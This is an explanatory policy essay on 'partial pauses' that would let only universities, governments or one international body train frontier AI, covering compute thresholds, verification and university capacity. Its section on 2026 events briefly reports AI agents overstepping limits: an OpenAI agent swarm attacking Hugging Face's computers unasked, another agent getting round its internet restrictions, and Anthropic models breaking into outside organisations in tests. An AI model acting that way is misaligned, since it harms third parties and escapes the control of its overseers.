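# Partial AI pauses: allowing only universities, governments or one international body to train frontier AI

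## What is a partial pause?

A partial pause is a rule that bars most developers from training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems but allows a named class of developers to continue. Proposals differ over which developers would be allowed. The usual candidates are universities, national governments, and a single organisation run jointly by many states. Everyone else would have to stay below a limit, usually a compute threshold, which caps the amount of computation used to train a system.

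The name is a little misleading, because the most advanced AI keeps improving under a partial pause. The permitted developers continue working on it, while everyone else has to stop. Companies could still sell their existing systems and build weaker ones, unless the rule also prohibited that.

### Training, weights and the frontier

A model like those behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training means finding good values for those numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times, running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Afterwards they train the model further on narrower material. One common method is reinforcement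 learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without repeating the training. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has at least two trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. At a byte or two per weight, that comes to a few terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Some developers publish their weights, which lets outsiders download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Others keep their weights private and sell access through a website or programming interface. A partial pause governs who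 may produce new weights, but if the permitted developer published its weights or had them stolen, the excluded developers would have the model without having trained it.

Frontier training means training a model that is at least as capable as the strongest existing systems. That standard rises over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in the spring of 2023 but is now far behind it. The definition is also hard to write into law because nobody knows for certain how capable a model will be until much of its training is over, which is the main reason most proposals use the amount of computation instead.

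Very few organisations train frontier AI. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate and that the others will struggle to catch up. The others include Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Alberto considers the Chinese companies too far behind to threaten the American position, but The Straits Times reported that they made significant progress in closing the gap during the summer of 2026.

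On either view, every developer on the list is a company, and no university, government or international organisation is publicly known to train frontier models. A partial pause is therefore much more drastic than it sounds. In any of its three usual forms, it would stop all current frontier developers from training frontier models and hand the work to an institution that has never done it. That institution would need to acquire chips, staff and probably the existing weights.

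### How it differs from other pauses

A total pause bars everyone from training above the limit until a certain date or until a condition is met. A conditional pause lets everyone continue until a test reveals something dangerous.

*Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, contains the most detailed early design for a conditional pause. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to create biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, hold back its release, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would be told of the result and halt their own work on similar models. Researchers would study the failure and add safeguards, and training would resume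 once the models met certain safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, from a purely voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one with legal force. It leaves open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, and how alike two models must be to count as similar. Alaga and Schuett think such an intrusive measure should be rare, but that setting the danger threshold too high would let a dangerous model through.

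A partial pause restricts training according to who the developer is, so two identical training runs could be legal for one developer and a crime for another. A conditional pause instead depends on what a model can do and treats all developers alike. A government could combine the two by requiring the permitted developer to stop when its own models fail a test, and a cautious partial pause would presumably include this requirement.

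The line between a partial pause and ordinary licensing is less clear. A licensing system lets any developer apply and train frontier AI if it meets the conditions, so it is not a partial pause. But if the conditions were so demanding that only a state laboratory could meet them, licensing would have the same effect as a partial pause.

### Where the idea came from

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They made no exception for any kind of developer. A month later Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who soon afterwards became chair of the British government's AI taskforce, proposed an exception in the Financial Times. He imagined an "island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside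 networks, where experts would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Trying to build AGI anywhere else would be illegal. The results could leave the island for commercial use only once the experts had shown them to be safe.

Later that year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a more formal version, in which only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be allowed to train AI above a compute threshold.

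The three-way list of universities, governments or one international institution dates from 2024, when a contributor to an online forum set it out in one sentence of a long essay on whether a pause was feasible. The essayist hoped that the many people who dismiss a pause as unrealistic would be less resistant to one with exceptions. The essayist drew on MAGIC for the international institution and, for governments, briefly discussed restricting civilian AI while leaving military and intelligence work to the state. Universities were only mentioned, and the essayist didn't say which ones would qualify, who would fund them or who would supervise them.

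### Two claims behind every version

Advocates of a partial pause need to argue both that competition makes developers careless and that some institutions deserve more trust with frontier AI than others.

Competition can discourage testing because testing takes time, and a developer that skips it can release its product sooner. Each developer might prefer that all of them be careful, but one that is careful alone could lose customers. For this reason, Alaga and Schuett expect that some developers will not test for dangerous capabilities if left to themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and so make the risks of AI worse.

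Amodei also believes that competition can spread responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Almost without fail, he reports, those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that this happens but doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm. To lead on safety practices, Anthropic also has to compete on capability, which pushes its rivals to go faster, and he thinks even the industry's best practices are still woefully inadequate. Amodei's evidence is an anecdote from an interested party. It shows that companies copy one another's good practices when recruits notice them, but not whether they would copy a practice that delayed them by six months.

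It is easier to argue that companies can't be trusted with frontier AI than to argue that anyone else can. thezvi quotes Amodei himself as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". But even if companies can't be trusted, a ministry or a university might not do better, so advocates of a partial pause need a positive reason to trust whoever is allowed to train. They could argue that universities have no product to rush to market, that voters can remove a government, or that a body to which all the major powers belong has no rival to beat, but all of these arguments are open to challenge.

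The claims about competition and trust support different restrictions. Allowing only one developer would end competition even if that developer were a company. Concern about trust alone would not require a limit on numbers, because a regulator could license every developer that proved reliable. The proposal for one international body relies mostly on the claim about competition. The proposal for universities relies almost entirely on the claim about trust, because there are thousands of universities and they also compete for money, staff and the credit of being first. The proposal for governments falls somewhere in between, because a national monopoly ends the race within a country but not between countries.

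Both claims also take for granted that somebody should be building frontier AI at all, which supporters of a total pause deny.

### Where matters stand

Companies imposed the pauses of 2026 on themselves. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September another of its agents got round the restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic, which had found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in a post of August 31 that it had paused its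 riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

No law required the companies to pause. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and its competitors had no duty to join in. Alaga and Schuett's scheme also includes a step in which companies pause together, which these companies left out.

Amodei's September essay was an attempt to supply the coordination. He gave two reasons for writing it. AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, possibly within 6 to 12 months. He asked for a slower pace, under a phrase that he linked to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and was explicit that this "does not mean halting model training". His plan has three parts:

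- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wants the companies to start setting standards voluntarily while legislation is pending. His plan does not require any existing developer to leave the field.

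In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might develop it first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. thezvi complains that this leaves it unclear whether Amodei would still object if every relevant party paused at once. The worry about authoritarian states is a weaker objection to a partial pause than to a total one, at least where the permitted developer is a democratic government, since that government would still be building AI. Amodei and supporters of a partial pause disagree mainly about whether companies can build AI safely.

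Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He writes that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning favours a partial pause over a total one if researchers need new frontier models to study, because a permitted developer could keep training them.

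Even his milder request divided opinion. Alberto says the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it, but President Trump rejected it. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the request an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

No country appears to have restricted frontier training by type of developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government before release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly legal briefing, the order expressly authorises no compulsory licence or permit for developing a model. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would limit the transfer abroad of leading models' weights and source code, but would not restrict who may train models.

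The most far-reaching American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would in effect impose a total pause followed by licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*) and would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Companies could then develop such systems with the government's authorisation (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

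The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. The word normally means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover AGI. The ban would apply to every "person or entity", and the summary mentions no exception for universities or the state. Both versions of the bill are in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says they are unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

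An earlier bill came closer to naming a permitted developer. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Its staff would have to recommend ways to manage or prevent the arrival of superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reported. The recommendations would have gone to Congress, and the bill itself would not have stopped any company from training frontier models.

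## How would the rule separate permitted from forbidden training?

A developer has to know whether a training run is legal before starting it, so a rule based on computation has to define what computation counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this more carefully than the other proposals. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would stop almost everyone from training frontier AI, but a partial pause could use most of its rules for counting computation.

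### Counting the operations

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the model performs two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each weight takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6.

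Take a model with 70 billion parameters. Suppose its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, about what leading models used at the start of 2025 according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Then:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer chooses the number of weights, N, and the amount of training data before training begins, so it can declare the total computation in advance. An inspector can then compare the declaration with the number of chips and how long they run. Some models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those N includes only the weights used. A regulator who multiplied by the full size of such a model would overestimate the computation.

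Whether a run exceeds the limit also depends on how the rule defines an operation. Chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, and developers increasingly train in these shorter formats. Scher and colleagues use the higher of two counts, the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the developer's own format, so switching formats can't bring a run under the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which, read literally, would count a run in 16-bit arithmetic as zero.

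A developer might also cut one large run into several small ones. The European Union's AI Act deals with this by counting the cumulative computation used to train a model.

### Where the line goes

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggested that only its proposed international consortium be allowed to carry out training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also sketched a scheme with two thresholds. Runs above the lower "Frontier Threshold" would face national oversight, with reporting and regular audits, and runs above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default.

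Miotti's draft treaty set compute thresholds for a similar scheme. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security. Nobody, including the military, could train above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues kept the 10^24 ban, started monitoring at 10^22, and added a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models. The laws that governments have passed or proposed use higher thresholds.

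| Rule | Oversight starts at | Ban starts at | Our run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No figure | 10^24 | Only the consortium may do it |
| Miotti | 10^21 | 10^24 | Illegal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Illegal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | – | 10^25, until licensing begins | Not covered by the pause |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Below the threshold |
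| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | 10^26 | None | Below the threshold |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover much more than frontier training. According to Caputo, even the European threshold of 10^25, which is ten times higher, covers GPT-4. By the middle of 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. A partial pause with this limit would therefore forbid companies from training models well behind the best ones, including new versions of many that the public already uses.

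Advocates of the 10^24 limit want it low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, and a low limit leaves a margin for error. But it would also shut down more harmless work, and a government that wanted only to stop frontier training would find 10^25 or 10^26 easier to defend.

### How fast a fixed limit wears out

The margin shrinks every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods and the limit is 10^24, a 100-fold margin. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, a margin of M lasts

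t = ln M ÷ ln r years.

With a 3-fold fall each year, the 100-fold margin lasts 4.2 years, and with a 6-fold fall it lasts 2.6 years. After that, an excluded company could produce the dangerous model with a legal training run.

Nobody knows r with any precision. Scher and colleagues assume 3-fold, from earlier research on language models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold, a range it takes from work published in 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made a new estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. To estimate how much capability extra computation adds when the methods stay the same, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained by the same recipe at different sizes. They credited the remaining improvement to better methods.

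The weak point is that there are only three families. One implies that the computation needed falls 4-fold a year, and another 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 20-fold figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which pools four earlier ones. The estimate relies mostly on the computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

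| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | How long a 100-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 6.6 to 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 years (range: for ever to 1.2 years) |
| Tadepalli | About 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 5 years (range 11 to 2.3) |

These estimates draw on overlapping data, so their rough agreement on a 2- to 6-fold range is weaker evidence than it seems. A regulator would be unwise to count on a 100-fold margin lasting more than two or three years.

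A single yearly rate may also be a poor description of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. For runs of around 10^16 FLOP, tiny by current standards, the gain could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. The large gains appear at large scale, where the limit would apply, and they came mostly from a few discoveries. At the scale of 2023, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. The margin could therefore hold for years and then shrink sharply after one discovery.

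All these rates come from years of unrestricted research, and a partial pause might lower them. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at frontier laboratories has recently grown roughly 2.4-fold a year, and finds that each doubling of cumulative research effort has about doubled efficiency. If companies cut research that they could no longer use at the frontier, methods should improve more slowly. But the permitted developer would still look for better methods. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that releasing a technique for getting the same capability from a smaller model could make the largest models much stronger. They want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

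The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve, and the drafts provide for this. Under Miotti's treaty, governments would review the limit at least once a year. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests how to decide the size of the cut. Regulators would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit whenever a model reached a known level with less computation than the previous record.

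The limit can't keep falling for long. If the computation needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, holding capability constant means cutting the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 operations in 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in a week. A few years later the limit would reach ordinary consumer computers, which nobody could monitor without intruding on everyone. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, which is far more controversial than limiting computation. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the threshold and concede that it may eventually stop working.

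### What the count leaves out

A rule can easily include reinforcement learning after the initial training on paper. Scher and colleagues define training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and their limit of 10^23 for existing models is less than 2% of our example run. Counting the computation is harder. The model has to complete many attempts before any weight changes, and the 6 × N × D formula doesn't cover that work, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count it. Caputo thinks the European wording would need to stretch "quite far" to capture models that gain their abilities this way. Leaving out reinforcement learning would be a serious omission, since it was the training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer of 2026.

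A finished model can also do better if its owner uses more computation to run it, for example by letting it reason at length before it answers. A training limit doesn't restrict this. Scher and colleagues accept this gap and say that closing it would take more invasive controls. In August 2025 they found it tolerable because they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. That judgement is out of date if Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, and excluded companies would keep the systems they already have.

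A company can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The count for the small model doesn't include the computation that went into the strong one, so the small model can be much more capable than a model with the same count would normally be. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. Distillation matters more under a partial pause than under a total one, because the permitted developer would keep producing stronger models to copy. If it sold access to them, excluded companies could collect millions of answers and train on them below the limit. Inspectors would have to look at the training data to notice, so it would help to require developers to show their data for every run above 10^22 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose.

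### Finding the chips and checking their use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides enforcement into two jobs: locating the chips, and making sure that no one is using known chips for a large training run.

The first job is feasible because few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues propose that every country register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. No such international register exists, so governments would have to build one from sales records, satellite images, electricity use and tips from insiders, all of which they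 can already obtain.

Big data centres are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. On their optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 1,000 chips could complete our example run in under eleven weeks, so agencies might not find a site big enough to break the rule.

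Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could help enforce the rule. Hausenloy and colleagues would require them to block any training run above the limit, and say that providers already track the size of their customers' runs for billing and other routine purposes. This is probably the quickest method to introduce. It works less well for developers that own their data centres, such as Google and xAI, because they would be policing themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add identity checks on people who buy or rent chips, much as banks check new customers.

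Inspectors could visit large sites to examine the training code, measure electricity use and network traffic, install cameras, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. Most of this requires no new technology. The United States already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. But AI has no comparable inspectorate, and companies and armies would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

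Mechanisms built into the chips could make these visits less frequent. One is a licence that the owner must keep renewing for the chip to work. Another restricts the fast connections between chips, so that nobody can join small groups into a large cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that not all of these mechanisms are ready, particularly those that need changes to the hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to put into chips. Weaker versions might take months, so a pause that began tomorrow would have to rely on visits and paperwork. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies over 20 ways of checking compliance, including sensors on the chips that would account for their computation, and lists the research problems that remain.

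### Telling authorised runs from the rest

Under a partial pause, an inspector who finds a large training run has to establish who is running it and whether it is the run that the regulator approved, whereas under a total pause the run would be a violation whoever was running it.

Some of the simplest checks are less useful when one developer is still allowed to train. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables in most data centres and largely rule out training there. But the permitted developer needs fast cables, and it could use them for a second, undeclared run or lend its chips to a company that isn't allowed to train. Its electricity use would look much the same from outside the building.

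The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues contains a procedure that would help, although they designed it for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer submits its code, data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before the run starts. The treaty's technical body can demand copies of the unfinished model during training and order a halt if it shows worrying abilities. The body could also authorise runs above the treaty's limit for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, so some large runs might need tracking even under this near-total pause. Using the procedure for frontier training would mean showing inspectors extremely valuable code and weights, which creates a risk of theft.

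Enforcement also depends on the number of sites. If one institution trains in one facility, as Hausenloy and colleagues prefer, any large run elsewhere is illegal and inspectors can concentrate on one building. If fifty universities may train, inspectors need to monitor all fifty and know what each is allowed to do.

The permitted developer also needs limits, or the rule would only determine who can race ahead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a way to check frontier development done under a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to build. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the consortium start with models no more capable than existing ones and expand slowly once it had proved them safe. If it could not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. An inspector could not enforce this until somebody decided what counts as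 proof.

Capping the size of the permitted developer's training runs, again measured by computation, would slow its progress less than one might expect. Ho and colleagues estimate that with computation held constant, better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. Their range for the first figure is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, but on the central estimate a developer that never increased its computation would still improve at more than half the recent pace. A cap on computation would therefore need to be combined with a conditional pause like Alaga and Schuett's, triggered by what the models can do.

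## Could universities do the training?

Nobody appears to have published a plan for letting only universities train frontier AI, an option the 2024 forum essay mentioned in passing. The closest arguments come from academics who want public institutions to build frontier AI alongside companies. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argued for this in an undated essay that treats GPT-4 as one of the most advanced models. The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos made a similar appeal in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), after OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Neither asks governments to stop companies from training frontier AI, so an advocate of a university exception would have to adapt their arguments.

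### The best case

Baldi points out that societies have long left fundamental questions to universities. He thinks AI raises two such questions: what kinds of intelligence are possible, and how to make AI safe. Engineers rely on fluid dynamics to build safe aircraft, and he expects safe AI to need a science of its own. He thinks leaving that work to companies alone is dangerous.

Koukoulopoulos is more concerned with incentives. Competition pushes companies towards fast, spectacular results, while science also needs careful checking, fair credit and people who understand the result. He is writing about mathematics, but an advocate could extend the point to safety. A university has no shareholders and no product to launch, so it should have less to lose from six more months of testing.

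Advocates of an exclusive right for universities could also argue that universities could be more open than companies, although none seem to have done so. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. A university could publish its methods and let outsiders look for mistakes. Its experts would also have less to lose than a company's by reporting that a model was dangerous.

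That independence might not last, because once a university had trained the strongest model, its staff would have a stake in the model's success. The university would then need outside inspectors as much as a company does. Researchers also don't have to train a model to study it. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would provide much of the benefit without closing any laboratory.

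Universities also compete for grants and credit, so several of them might race much as companies do. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that universities often treat winning grants as a sign of excellence, which encourages academics to pursue fundable work over the work they think matters most.

### What academics have to train on

Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from companies in 2025, one from academia, and five that the two produced together. Companies accounted for 92% of the total and academia for 1%. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models on the underlying list by hand, so the list is not a complete count, and a notable model need not be a frontier one. Klyman, Bao and colleagues wrote in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) that no university could build a frontier system to match industry's, and that companies had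 over 1,000 times more computing power.

Most academics have very little computing power. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that a typical one could use four chips for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting computing power. The sample was small, but Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found a median of four chips in conference papers on large general-purpose models, which came from companies as well as universities. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Only about a sixth of the papers reported the number of chips.

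Whole universities have more computing power, but still not enough to train frontier AI. Texas A&M is spending $45 million on a machine with 760 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) expect it to be among the most powerful AI computers at any North American university. Colossus 1, which xAI built, has 200,000 chips of the same generation, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. Shu and colleagues estimate that computing power grows by about 18% a year at universities and 78% in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry's computing power to universities' doubles roughly every 20 months.

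Public programmes don't close the gap. The main American one is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Allen and Taufer report that its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, and a bill in Congress would write the programme into law, according to UIDP, an association of universities and companies. But NAIRR divides its computing power among many small projects, while training a frontier model requires one project to use an enormous cluster for months.

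### A Swiss model, scaled up

Apertus, a language model released in September 2025, shows how far universities have got. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The example run used earlier to explain compute thresholds had the same numbers of parameters and tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) put the training computation at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP in *Apertus*, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10^24 that the rule of thumb gives.

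The team used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer. Engineers had to disable a faulty driver feature, patch the operating system and move data to faster storage before the machine ran steadily. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think that, with those problems solved, 4,096 chips could repeat the training in about 90 days. They compare their model mainly with others whose weights are public, but claim a leading place only among fully open models, whose developers also publish the data and code.

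The largest published estimate for a company's model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which is 74 times as much as Apertus. A rough cost for a run of that size follows from four assumptions:

- Each chip does as much useful work per hour as it would in the 90-day Apertus run, including the time lost to failures.
- Each chip draws 560 watts, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues assume.
- Renting a chip costs $2 to $3 an hour. The 2024 price that Khandelwal and colleagues give for a five-year reservation of older chips works out at about $1.86.
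- Buying a chip with its share of the surrounding equipment costs $59,000, as at Texas A&M.

| | Apertus | A run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 6.74 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Chip-hours | 8.8 million | 660 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 4,096 | 304,000 |
| Power for the chips alone | 2.3 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Cost of renting | $18–27 million | $1.3–2 billion |
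| Cost of buying the chips | $240 million | $18 billion |

Alps would need about seven years for the larger run if it did nothing else. Newer chips would lower the cost, but reinforcement learning would probably raise it, because chips do less useful work while a model generates its attempts. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so joining the frontier now would probably cost more.

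Even the rental bill is far beyond a university's research budget. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of 57 American computing departments in which a department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in 2025. One training run would cost as much as 30 to 40 such departments spend on research in a year.

A government could pay for the training, and it wouldn't have to wait for new chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, so 304,000 chips would be less than 2% of it. A partial pause would stop companies from using their clusters for frontier training, and the state could rent some of them for universities. Better methods might also reduce the cost. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks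 to careful selection of its training data. Those tests don't cover everything frontier models can do, but the result suggests that non-commercial developers could compete with fewer resources.

Experience is harder to obtain. In October 2026 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced a partnership with the French company Mistral to build a model for analysing particle collisions. CERN has vast amounts of data and extensive computing expertise, but Mistral is to contribute its experience of large-scale training. Universities could hire people from the excluded companies, which would have less use for them, but then many of the universities' frontier staff would be the people the rule was meant to replace.

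### Secrecy, staff and sponsors

The Apertus team published its model's weights, unfinished versions of the model, its training code and the scripts that prepared its data. If a university allowed to train frontier AI did the same, it would be giving its model to the developers excluded by the pause. It would therefore have to keep its weights secret and probably hold back papers on efficient training as well, which removes much of the argument for choosing universities because they work openly.

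A partial remedy is to divide the laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests tiers of security and access for a proposed European laboratory, with open research in one tier and sensitive work in another. Outside scientists could then test the finished model without learning how to make one. In the United States, a law that stopped academics from publishing would invite a First Amendment challenge, so the government would do better to make secrecy a condition of the licence or grant.

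Keeping the weights secret would also limit who could work on the project, and stricter security would make it less like a university department. Universities recruit students and researchers from all over the world, and many of them stay only a few years. American export rules largely exempt research that a university intends to publish. A secret project could lose that exemption and might then need a government licence before showing controlled technology to a foreign student.

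Universities also create spin-off companies. Z.ai, one of the Chinese developers on Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025, grew out of Tsinghua University. American universities can own and license inventions made with federal money. A university with an exclusive right to train frontier AI would hold the most valuable licence in the industry. If a spin-off obtained that licence, shareholders would again profit from frontier AI, which choosing a university was meant to prevent. The rule would have to forbid exclusive licences and stop staff from owning shares in companies that sell the model.

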